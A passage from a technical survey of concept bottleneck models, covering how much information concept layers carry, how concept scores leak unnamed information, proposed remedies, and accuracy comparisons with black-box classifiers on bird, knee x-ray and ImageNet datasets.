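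The black box can also gain an advantage in estimation. When the best model in a class has an error near zero, estimation error may shrink in proportion to the number of examples instead of its square root. If only the black-box class contains such a model, the black box may learn faster even though its class is larger.

The analysis covers yes-or-no classification and mostly assumes that training finds the model with the lowest error on the training data. It also requires the designer to decide which models count as interpretable without looking at that data. A designer who extracts the concepts from the training set violates this condition, and Dziugaite and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

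They add that a readable model can be harder to find even when it is just as accurate. Their example is a rule made of three groups of conditions, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". Finding such a rule from examples takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. Any such rule can also be written as a long list of clauses like "A or C or E" that must all hold, and an algorithm can learn that version in polynomial time. With 100 yes-or-no variables, however, there are 8 million possible clauses, so the learned rule may be far too long to read.

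Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, apply similar reasoning to concept lists. They compare a predictor that uses an input's full embedding, the list of numbers by which a pretrained network represents it, with one that uses only concept scores computed from the embedding. Their theorem has the form

risk with concepts = (1 − a) × risk without concepts + b × ε.

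Here ε measures how much of the true predictor lies outside the directions the concepts cover. The discount a is larger for shorter lists. Both a and b grow with the number of training examples, so omissions matter more as data accumulate. The theorem assumes that the correct output is an exact linear function of the embedding, that the loss is squared error, and that inputs vary equally in every direction. Real embeddings are unlikely to satisfy all these assumptions.

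Their experiments nonetheless followed the predicted pattern. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, lists of fewer than 100 concepts did better with few training examples, and lists of more than 200 did better with many. They also concede that some tasks depend on features people don't know about, and that no list of human concepts would bring ε close to zero for those tasks.

Losing information can help when conditions change. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained classifiers on dogs in one setting, such as boats, and tested them on dogs in another. The concept-based model beat the full embedding on all 12 such tasks, typically by more than 10%. They attribute this to the concepts leaving out misleading background features. The conditional-information formula is consistent with this result because it measures the loss for a single distribution of data. A cue that reliably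 predicts "dog" in that distribution counts as useful information, even if it misleads the model elsewhere.

### How much a concept layer can carry

The number of possible combinations of concept values limits how much information a concept layer can carry, whatever the task. Forty yes-or-no attributes have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, about a trillion, so they carry at most 40 bits. The limit is lower when some attributes exclude one another. The 112 bird attributes come in 28 groups, and if at most one attribute in each group can be true, they carry at most about 65 bits.

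This limit is often far above what the task requires. Identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits, and even the 22 attributes in the incomplete bird dataset could carry about 14 bits. The strict model still misidentified more than half the birds because those attributes weren't the ones needed to tell the species apart.

A longer list raises the limit considerably. The number of ways to choose 32 concepts from a list of 33,000, roughly the length of Steerling-8B's, is

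33,000! / (32! × 32,968!) ≈ 2³⁶³,

so the choice alone carries roughly 360 bits. If each chosen concept also has a strength, which the computer stores as a 16-bit number, the layer could carry up to 512 bits more. Forty attributes with 16-bit values could carry 640 bits instead of 40. These are theoretical maximums, and a network may use much less. But they show that a real-valued concept layer can be narrow in the number of its units and still have room for a great deal of information that its concept names don't describe.

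How much information the layer needs to carry depends on its position in the network. A layer just before a language model's output layer, where Steerling-8B has its concept module, only has to convey the probabilities of the next token. Naming one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. Conveying the whole distribution takes more, but the layer doesn't have to preserve the rest of the hidden state. If the hidden state also contains a character's hometown and the next word doesn't depend on it, the layer can drop it without making the prediction at that token worse.

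The same layer placed halfway through the network would have to preserve more information. In most language models, the computation for later words uses the hidden states of earlier ones, so a strict bottleneck there would also have to preserve the hometown in case it matters three paragraphs later. In the formula, Y would then stand for everything the later layers need to produce, not just one token. Similarly, a layer that feeds an image decoder has to carry all the information from the input that affects the finished picture.

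Kůr and colleagues tested how much a lossy concept layer affects the image classifier ResNet-50. They replaced its internal values with reconstructions built from 5 to 50 automatically discovered concepts. They also proved an upper limit on the resulting output error, equal to the reconstruction error times the largest factor by which the rest of the network can amplify a change. Just before the final layer, the actual output error was about a quarter of this limit, mainly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the final layer was insensitive. A concept layer near the output can therefore lose much of the hidden state and affect the output less than the worst case suggests. However, the discovered concepts have no guaranteed meaning, so the test doesn't show that named concepts would do as well.

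### Drawing the missing detail from noise

The main reply to the information argument is that a generator doesn't have to receive every detail of its output. Given "smiling" and "blond", it can make up the background, the lighting and the shape of the nose. Formally, the generator first draws concepts c from their distribution p(c) in real images. It then uses random numbers to draw an image x from p(x|c), the distribution of real images with those concepts. Summing over all concepts gives

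Σ p(c) p(x|c) = p(x),

which is exactly the distribution of real images. An ideal generator of this kind could have a perfect FID with eight concepts, or with none. The limit of 256 different faces from eight yes-or-no concepts applies only if the decoder receives no noise.

Research on image compression leads to the same conclusion. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) shows that a decoder can produce images with the same distribution as the originals at any bit rate, but that each image must then differ more from its original than it would without this requirement. *On Perceptual Lossy Compression* (2021) explains that the requirement at most doubles the squared error. *Conditional Perceptual Quality Preserving Image Compression* (2023) finds the same limit when the decoder must match the distribution of images that share a given code.

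A single pixel illustrates the factor of two. Suppose the code leaves two equally likely brightness values, 100 and 140. A decoder that minimises squared error outputs 120, a value the pixel never has, and its squared error is always 400. Over a whole image, such averaging causes blur. A decoder that picks 100 or 140 at random is exactly right half the time and has a squared error of 1,600 otherwise, for an average of 800. Its images look sharper but are less accurate copies.

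*FlexTok* (Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues, 2025) tests this experimentally. The system compresses a 256-by-256-pixel image into between 1 and 256 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 64,000, so one token carries about 16 bits. A decoder then turns noise into an image that fits the tokens. A second network learned to generate token sequences for a requested class, such as "golden retriever". With anywhere from 8 to 128 tokens, the generated images had an FID below 2, even though eight tokens hold only about 128 bits and the image consists of 196,608 colour values. When the system reconstructed existing photographs, more tokens brought the results closer to the originals, as the theory predicts. FlexTok's tokens are learned codes without names, so the experiment shows that a small code can be enough for a good FID, but not that a small list of human concepts can be.

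For language models, the reply mostly fails, because cross-entropy loss tests whether a prediction fits its particular context. Random numbers contain no information about whether the doctor in a story is a woman. A strict model that lacks this fact can output "he" or "she" at random, and over many stories it may use each word about as often as real authors do. It will still be wrong half the time, and its loss at those tokens will remain 0.69 nats. The same applies to an image generator that must follow a detailed request or edit an existing photograph. If no concept records colour, random noise can produce a plausible scarf but can't reliably produce the red one that the user asked for.

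Even where the reply works, the noise determines some of what the concepts were supposed to determine. Once sampled, the random numbers fix every unnamed feature of the image, so they act as an unnamed channel. In the extreme case, the decoder ignores the concepts and generates the whole image from noise, as an ordinary GAN does. FID alone can't detect this, so removing the unnamed channel is a more informative test.

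A well-behaved generator uses noise only for features that the concepts leave open. A user can then hold the noise fixed, switch "smiling" on and off, and see what changes. This may be enough for someone who wants to control eight attributes, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know why the model produced a particular picture. For example, if most of the doctors in the training photographs were men, the decoder will learn to turn most noise samples into male doctors. If the concept list has no entry for sex, the concept layer will not reveal this pattern, and the user will have no concept to change to correct it.

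## The view that equal quality comes from unnamed information

Koh and colleagues found that their concept models made about as many errors as ordinary networks. If a short list of concepts has to lose information, such a match needs an explanation. The list may be complete for the task, as it is for the bird dataset with all 112 attributes. Critics suspect that the concept values often carry information beyond the named concepts, and that the model relies on it. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the usual training allows this, because the concept loss rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

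### How a concept score can carry extra information

Suppose two equally common bird species differ only in the shape of their beaks, and 72% of the birds in each species have red wings. The model's only concept is "red wing". In a photograph from the front, the beak is visible but the wings are not. The best honest score for "red wing" is then 0.72 for every bird, which leaves the rest of the model to guess the species. Joint training can do better:

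1. The concept network g sees the beak. It gives birds with hooked beaks a score of 0.73 and birds with straight beaks a score of 0.71.
2. These scores are slightly wrong, which raises the concept loss by about 0.00025 nats per photograph.
3. The label network f puts a weight of 500 on the difference between the score and 0.72. That gives odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of the right species, and the task loss falls from 0.69 nats to less than 0.01.

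This trick lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above roughly 2,700. A user who reads "red wing: 0.73" sees a plausible estimate and nothing about the beak.

The extra information can also be spread over several concepts. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) describes a classifier that rates "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs. Both animals have both features, but f can tell them apart by comparing the two scores.

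Espinosa Zarlenga defines two forms of leakage. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the unit's value, Y is the correct output and I is the mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another. In the example, true wing colour reveals nothing about the species, while the score reveals nearly 0.69 nats. Inter-concept leakage is the same excess with a different concept in place of Y, as when the score for "red wing" reveals the shape of the beak. Researchers can only estimate these quantities when a concept's value is a long list of numbers. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose an information-theoretic measure for such cases.

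### Tests with too few or irrelevant concepts

One way to detect leakage is to give a model concepts that couldn't support its accuracy by themselves. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports such a test on the arthritis x-rays, which come with ten clinical concepts. The researchers trained models with only one concept each and compared them with an oracle that predicts the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept alone. Averaged over the ten concepts, the oracle's root-mean-square error was 0.69. The jointly trained models had an error of 0.47, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Since a perfect detector of one concept could do no better than the oracle, the joint models must have used other information from the x-ray. Independently trained models had an error of 0.68, about the same as the oracle's.

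Joint training encourages leakage, but leakage can also happen without it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with every 4 and 5 removed. They first trained a network to detect two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. Once it was trained, they trained a second network to decide from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept values can't distinguish odd digits from even ones here, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

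The scores were informative because they reflect how closely an image resembles a 4 or a 5. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, the direction along which they vary most. That component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a model with a missing concept. Each example in their synthetic data has three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is yes if at least two are true. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can be sure of the answer when they agree, which happens half the time, and has to guess otherwise. That limits accuracy to 75% and the AUC to 0.875. A jointly trained model with units for only two concepts had an AUC of 0.999. Either unit alone predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the concepts were independent.

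The amount of leakage depends on design details unrelated to the concepts. In another synthetic task, the true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy. A model that used predicted scores reached 95.9% when the concept units could take any value, and 89.5% when a sigmoid function limited them to between 0 and 1. A concept model's accuracy is therefore not a good measure of how relevant its concepts are.

### Random words as concepts

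If scores carry information regardless of their names, even meaningless concepts should work when there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues created such concepts by drawing random flat boundaries through the space of digit images and labelling each image by the side it fell on. They then predicted whether a digit was even, either from the true 0-or-1 labels or from a network's scores for them.

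| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true labels | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the pixels directly reached 99%. The middle column shows that even yes-or-no answers to arbitrary questions, if there are many, locate an image fairly well.

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the same effect with words. They used CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space, so the similarity between a photograph and a phrase can serve as a concept score. For the 200 bird species, they compared attributes written by the language model GPT-3 with random strings of one to five English words. With 512 phrases, the random words did as well as the attributes. Their accuracy fell slightly with 256 phrases and sharply with 64.

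The explanation is geometric. CLIP describes a photograph by a list of numbers, and each score is a weighted sum of them. Random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions, so as many scores as there are numbers preserve the whole list. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a version of this for completely random weights. Take any linear classifier with weights w that works directly on d numbers. A linear classifier that sees only k random concept scores can imitate it with an expected squared error of at most

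λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The limit falls steadily as k grows and reaches zero when k equals d. Fewer concepts may be enough in practice. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that a network's internal values tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than d, in which case a modest number of random scores can preserve them.

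### Counting effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues responded with a measure called the number of effective concepts, or NEC. It is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class:

NEC = (total number of nonzero weights) / (number of classes).

The toy bird classifier gives both the cormorant and the crow four nonzero weights, so its NEC is 4. If training removed "red breast" for both species and "hooked beak" for the crow, the cormorant would have three weights and the crow two, for an NEC of 2.5. The proposal is to compare models at the same low NEC, such as 5, where a person can read every concept behind a decision and random concepts are less able to reconstruct the image.

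Under this restriction, with CLIP features and an NEC of 5, a model using random concepts identified 25.4% of the birds, while VLG-CBM, whose concept labels come from an object detector that finds things described in text, identified 60.4%. A short explanation of a model with many weights can also mislead. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each species, three older concept models changed between 49% and 98% of their predictions, so a list of the "top five concepts" in those models leaves out much of what determined the answer.

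A low NEC doesn't rule out leakage. With features from another network, ResNet-18, random concepts still identified 68.9% of the birds at an NEC of 5. VLG-CBM reached 75.8%, but LF-CBM, an older method with meaningful concept names, reached only 53.5%. Each species can use a different five of the 512 random concepts, so the layer as a whole still carries a lot of information. NEC also limits only the number of concepts, not how much each score conveys. The jointly trained knee models leaked heavily with only one concept each.

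### When a concept has the wrong name

Schmalwasser and colleagues study a related problem in concept layers that developers add to a finished network. The concept labels for these layers usually come from a separate collection of images or from a model that matches images to text. With either source, a unit can learn to respond to something other than the concept it is named after. For example, a labelling model might apply the label "boat" to any image that contains water. The researchers call a layer faithful if its units detect the intended concepts in the images the network will actually process.

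They tested this on synthetic images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. Each model had a classifier trained on its own concept scores. They then replaced that classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right answer whenever the concepts are correct.

| Source of concept labels | Accuracy with trained classifier | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% |
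| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| True labels, visually different images | 100% | 21% |
| Object detector (VLG-CBM) | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. The trained classifiers had adapted to whatever the units actually measured, so the failure did not show in their accuracy. VLG-CBM did worst, although it was designed to make concepts more faithful. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this to the detector, which was trained on natural photographs and performed poorly on geometric shapes against a white background. The result may be weak evidence about birds, but it shows that neither high accuracy nor a low NEC guarantees correct names.

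The row with random errors did well because random mistakes average out in training, while systematic ones, like the boats, don't. Where the problem is a mismatch between two sets of images, developers can estimate it without concept labels for the new images by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The more easily the classifier succeeds, the less they should trust the concepts. In the synthetic tests, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors.

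Unfaithfulness differs from leakage. A "boat" unit that detects only water is unfaithful, but it may carry no extra information. A "red wing" unit can detect red wings well and still leak information about the beak. Neither fault can be identified from the accuracy of the final output.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to pass only 0 or 1 to the label network. In the beak example, 0.73 and 0.71 would both become 1, and the hidden signal would disappear. Havasi and colleagues call these 0-or-1 values hard concepts. They train the label network on true concepts, then draw values according to g's probabilities and average the predictions over 200 draws. They compared this method with models that pass on the scores themselves, using the full bird dataset.

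| Model | Species correct | All 112 attributes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Scores, independent training | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Hard concepts | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard concepts, predicted one after another | 81.7% | 81.4% |

With λ at 0.01, the model almost never got every attribute right but still identified the correct species about as often as the best model. When the researchers supplied the true value of every attribute, the jointly trained models still made mistakes, because the corrections erased the information hidden in the attribute scores.

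Hard concepts scored about three percentage points lower here. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of that loss by letting each attribute's prediction depend on the earlier ones, so the model can learn that "fur" and "scales" don't occur together. Training then took about 4.6 hours instead of 2.1. The hard models also had a two-layer label network while the others had a linear one, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. Hard concepts can only match a black box if the concept list is complete, as it was in this test.

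Independent training removes the incentive to leak, because f never learns from g's scores. In the table, it does about ten points worse than the best joint model. It also doesn't ensure that g uses the right part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a value, and the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird under both joint and independent training. The paper acknowledges that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this task.

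*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) separates the two stages further. A frozen model describes each image in several captions, a filter deletes class names, and a text classifier predicts the label from the remaining words alone. The paper describes the design as free of leakage by construction, and the classifier can't see the image or influence the captions. But a captioning model that recognises a species may describe it in characteristic phrases, and the digit experiment shows that unintended information can get through even when nothing in training rewards it.

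Another approach penalises the extra information directly. Almudévar and colleagues train a small component to predict each unit's value from its true concept, and penalise the unit for deviating from that prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are +3 and −3. The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every unit. If the unit's average value tracks its probability, scores of 0.73 and 0.71 correspond to values of about 1.38 and 1.26. With that much noise, a single reading would identify the species only about 52% of the time. As with hard concepts, the better the penalty works, the more a model with an incomplete concept list loses. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, propose a different way to keep graded scores without leaked information. They use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network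 several times with random units switched off.

Designers can also give the missing information its own route, hoping to keep it out of the concepts, but extra space alone doesn't achieve this. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to their model that lacked a concept, the unit didn't reliably pick up that concept, and the two named units continued to leak it. Removing correlations between units wasn't enough either, because uncorrelated values can still be related. For example, a number equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square but completely determines it.

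A stronger penalty uses a second network that learns to detect the named concepts in the unnamed channel, while the main model learns to prevent that detection. Gao and colleagues describe a language model, CB-LLM, that is trained this way. The unnamed channel may still carry information about the concepts that the detector misses. Even if the separation is perfect, the named concepts explain only part of the output, because the unnamed channel also affects it.

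### The case for a declared unnamed channel

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that drawback but argues that critics are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Real lists of concepts are rarely complete, so a model that excludes all unnamed information will often be too inaccurate to use. The test is whether a user can still read and correct the named part. On this account, leakage is "benign" if the unnamed part supplies what the concepts leave out and the information about each concept stays in the part that a user edits.

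To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the model for predicting the wrong label after its concept values are replaced with the true ones and the unnamed units are left unchanged. The bird model with 22 attributes and 500 unnamed units used this term. It was far more accurate than its strict counterpart, and with several attributes corrected, it was more accurate than the strict model with all of them corrected. When an ordinary network was trained with the same term on 22 of its units, those units came to predict the corresponding attributes with an average AUC of 0.81, even though they never had concept labels.

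The hybrid also seemed to use its concepts much as the strict model did. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the hybrid's five largest weights matched the strict model's top five, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the strict model and 2.0 for a hybrid without the extra term. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because five hundred small weights on unnamed units can together outweigh five large ones. In the pruning test by Srivastava and colleagues, the top five often failed to determine a prediction.

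The reply is therefore more convincing when developers also measure the channel. Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score based on information instead of accuracy:

C = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X),

where the C inside the brackets stands for the concepts and X for the input. Suppose guessing among 200 equally common species gives a loss of 5.3 nats, the concepts reduce it to 1.3, and the unnamed channel reduces it further to 0.3. The concepts then supply 4 of the 5 available nats, for a score of 0.8. In their experiments, a model with hard concepts and an unnamed channel matched the joint model's accuracy on incomplete lists. With the channel averaged out, it did as well as a model that never had one, and corrections to its concepts remained effective.

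A high score shows what the concepts could supply, not what the model takes from them, since the unnamed channel may duplicate them.

### How to tell use from leakage

Researchers can look for leakage by training a new predictor on the true concept values alone, as in the knee experiment. If the original model is more accurate than this predictor, it must be using information beyond those values. It may still leak even if it is less accurate, because poor concept detection can hide the gain. Researchers can also compare the model with one that has the same number of random concepts and the same NEC, which shows how much accuracy is possible when the concepts have no meaning.

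The more direct test is to replace every concept score with its true 0-or-1 value, and the unnamed channel with values typical of other examples that share those concepts. If accuracy falls well below that of the fresh predictor, either the model was relying on information that the replacement removed, or its label network never learned to use clean concepts. Retraining only the label network on the clean values separates the two explanations, because retraining can teach the network to use clean concepts but can't restore the removed information.

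Changing one concept at a time then shows whether the model uses it as its name implies. In a face generator, researchers can switch "smiling" on while keeping the noise and the unnamed channel fixed, and use a separate classifier to check that the face smiles and its other labelled features stay the same. For a language model, the corresponding test is to remove the unnamed part, such as the residual in Steerling-8B, and measure how much the loss rises.

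## How much accuracy concept-based classifiers lose

Around 2009, researchers built classifiers that recognised faces and animals through named concepts, but ordinary neural networks soon outperformed them. According to Koh and colleagues, this created the impression that using concepts reduces accuracy. In 2020, they tested this by comparing concept-based classifiers with matched controls.

### Birds and knees

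The knee task is to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. Its error below is the root-mean-square error, measured in grades.

| Model | Knee error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Concepts, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Concepts, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black box | 0.441 | 17.5% |
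| Black box with concepts as a second task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The concept models did slightly better than the black box on the x-rays. On the bird photographs, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the black box's, and the other two concept models' error rates were 6.5 to 6.8 points higher. The joint bird model used a λ of 0.01. Havasi and colleagues later found that a model with this setting almost never gets all 112 attributes right.

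The concept models trained on labels that the black box never saw. The last row of the table controls for this with a network that also learned to predict the concepts but didn't have to use them for its answer. Compared with this network, the joint model's advantage on the knee task shrinks from 0.023 to 0.007, and its deficit on the bird task grows to 3.7 points. Some of the apparent benefit of a bottleneck therefore comes from the extra labels.

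The knee result is unsurprising, since radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade. The concepts also saved data: a sequential model trained on a quarter of the x-rays did about as well as the black box trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues analyse a simplified case that helps explain this. The k concepts are a noisy linear function of d inputs, and the target is a noisy linear function of the concepts. Excess error is the error above the lowest achievable. With plenty of training data, the excess error of an independently trained concept model, divided by that of a direct model, is at most

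((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the target. With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts and ten times as much noise in the target as in the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.1. This analysis assumes a complete list of concepts, so it describes the knees better than most tasks.

A concept model that is less accurate than a black box on familiar photographs can also be more accurate on unfamiliar ones. In another test, each bird species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind during testing. On the new backgrounds, the black box misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint concept model 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training photographs showed it against many backgrounds, and the concept model was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

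### Replacing each score with a vector

A single number per concept leaves little room for detail. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept a vector, or list of numbers, instead. For "webbed feet", the model works as follows:

1. It computes two vectors from the photograph, one for webbed feet being present and one for their being absent.
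2. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs a probability p that the feet are webbed.
3. The model mixes the vectors, taking p times the first plus 1 − p times the second.
4. A linear layer predicts the species from the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

A user corrects a concept by setting p to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. The training procedure makes these corrections at random, with probability 0.25 for each concept, so that the final layer learns to respond to them. With 16 numbers per vector, the 112 bird attributes occupy 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

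The vectors help most when yes-or-no concepts leave out relevant information. In one synthetic task, the model must decide whether two arrows point roughly the same way, and the concepts record only whether each arrow points towards a fixed reference direction. Those two yes-or-no answers aren't enough to decide this, but vectors can store the directions themselves. The embedding model was up to 45 percentage points more accurate than models with one number per concept. In a second test, eight facial attributes defined 256 classes, but only six of the attributes had labels. The embedding model was 5 points more accurate than a network of the same size trained without concept labels, though the extra labels may again explain part of the gain.

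On birds, *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports nearly the same accuracy for a concept embedding model (81.8%) and a black box (81.7%). It also tests two related models that use the concept vectors to choose a formula but apply it only to the concept scores. LICEM, whose formula is a weighted sum, reached 70.4%, and DCR, which uses logical rules, reached 19.8%. Matching the black box seems to depend on giving the final layer the vectors as input.

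It is doubtful that a concept embedding model counts as a strict bottleneck, because a user sees only each concept's probability, while the classifier uses a whole vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all information still flows through concepts, because the concept labels help train the whole vector. They also found that, among birds with white wings, the "white wings" vectors group photographs by species. They treat this as a richer version of the concept, but it also means that the vector carries information the concept's name doesn't describe.

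### What the bird scores contain

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's accuracy on the CUB bird dataset its visible concept scores can explain. They trained a new linear classifier on those scores alone, and then on the same scores rounded to yes or no.

Two kinds of concept labels were used. The usual labels come from a majority vote, so every photograph of a species has the same attributes, even those a given photograph doesn't show. The original labels record what one annotator saw in each photograph. The two sets agree on only about 82% of entries.

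| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | From graded scores | From yes-or-no scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Joint bottleneck, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Embedding model, photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Joint bottleneck, photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

The embedding model's scores account for much less than its full accuracy, especially with photograph labels. A classifier trained on the embedding vectors recovers nearly all the rest, so the vectors contain the information that the scores lack. The joint bottleneck's scores account for most of its accuracy, but they may not describe what a person would see. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' own answers for each photograph, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds.

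The bird attributes are complete only after a majority vote gives every image of a species the same labels. If a sparrow faces away from the camera, its labels may still include "striped breast", and a network can predict this correctly only by recognising the species from something else in the image. Rounding each predicted score to yes or no doesn't remove that shortcut.

The 37.5% result suggests that the 2.4-point gap in the original bird experiment greatly understates how much accuracy is lost by relying only on attributes visible in the photograph. A concept model limited to those attributes could still score higher than 37.5%, because a single annotator makes mistakes and a yes-or-no answer omits shades of colour that a network could legitimately use.

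Saralajew and colleagues investigated the shortcut by limiting how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. Species accuracy was 72% with scores from ResNet-50, which uses the whole image, and 43% with scores from patches of 33 by 33 pixels. The smaller view also reduced the accuracy of the concept predictions from 95.8% to 90.4%, so lost context isn't the only possible cause of the drop. Adding joint training to the small-patch model raised species accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy to 70.6%.

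They also blurred the body part that each concept describes. This lowered the embedding model's concept scores by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the effect of blurring a random area. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

### Concept lists written by language models

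Few datasets have attribute labels for every class, so researchers looked for ways to get concepts with less labeling. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models take a trained network and use example images to find a direction in its internal space for each concept. They then classify new images by their positions along those directions. Label-free concept bottleneck models need no concept labels from people. GPT-3 lists the features of each class, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each image matches each feature. The concept layer is trained to reproduce these scores, and a linear classifier predicts the class from them. LaBo, another 2023 method, also gets its concepts from a language model.

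The published results on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, are hard to compare. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) quotes 72.0% accuracy for the label-free method and 84.0% for LaBo. Cagliyan and colleagues list 67.5% and 72.1% for the same two methods with convolutional networks. The 12-point difference between the two LaBo results probably comes mostly from the image encoder, and it is larger than most of the gaps researchers are trying to measure.

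Tapli and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each concept model with a linear classifier on the same frozen encoder. They also explain why random words work as well as real concepts in the label-free design. Its concept layer and classifier are both linear, so together they amount to one linear classifier on the encoder's output. They added a non-linear step inside the concept layer to prevent this. Replacing the relevant concepts with meaningless strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, whereas it had made almost no difference without the added step.

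Making the concept names matter reduced accuracy. With ResNet-50 as the encoder, the non-linear concept model reached 82.3% on this subset, compared with 91.3% for the direct classifier. Training the concept model to imitate the direct classifier's probabilities as well as to predict the right class, a method called distillation, raised its accuracy to 85.5%. Tapli and colleagues caution that the distilled model may encode information about the label beyond its declared concepts.

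The choice of vision-language model had a larger effect. The 85.5% result used SAIL, and switching to SigLIP raised accuracy to 90.1%. With a stronger image encoder, Perception Encoder, the concept model reached 96.1% and the direct classifier 96.6%. But on Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 categories, the distilled model with ResNet-50 and SAIL reached 35.4%, 11.9 points below the direct classifier's 47.3%.

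The researchers' test of the concept lists didn't predict this failure. The test measures the entropy of an image's concept scores, which is low when the image matches a few concepts much better than the rest. Average entropy was 3.08 for Places365 and 3.66 for the ImageNet subset, so the scene concepts appeared to fit better. But a list can give each image a few strong matches and still omit the concepts that distinguish a home kitchen from a restaurant kitchen.

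### How many concepts a classifier needs

Accuracy usually rises with the number of concepts and then levels off. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which averages results over bird images and two sets of small photographs, 50 concepts gave reasonable accuracy and the gains nearly stopped at 300. The number of concepts needed didn't depend on the number of classes.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, look for the smallest useful set. They begin with a frozen encoder, a large pool of features from a sparse autoencoder, and a black-box "teacher" that classifies from the same encoder. Their method then adds one feature at a time:

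1. It fits the teacher's outputs as a linear function of the features chosen so far and calculates the remainder, R.
2. It takes the examples with the largest remainders and finds the regions of each that influenced the teacher but not the current concept model.
3. It makes a shortlist of the features that are most active in those regions.
4. It adds the feature with the highest score ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists feature j's activations over the whole dataset. A high score means that the feature's activations line up with the teacher's unexplained outputs.

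The final set has a few dozen features, about a tenth as many as in earlier methods that also need no concept labels. Training then randomly drops features from the end of the list, so the classifier learns to work with only the first few. It can therefore stop after fewer features on an easy image than on a hard one.

Stammer and colleagues describe their method's accuracy across six image datasets and two text datasets as "close to" the teacher's in one place and as matching or exceeding it in another, so any loss is small. But the method chooses features for their usefulness and names them only afterwards, and the researchers say a person should still check the names. The result shows that a classifier can work with few features, which is easier than working with few concepts that a person chose in advance.

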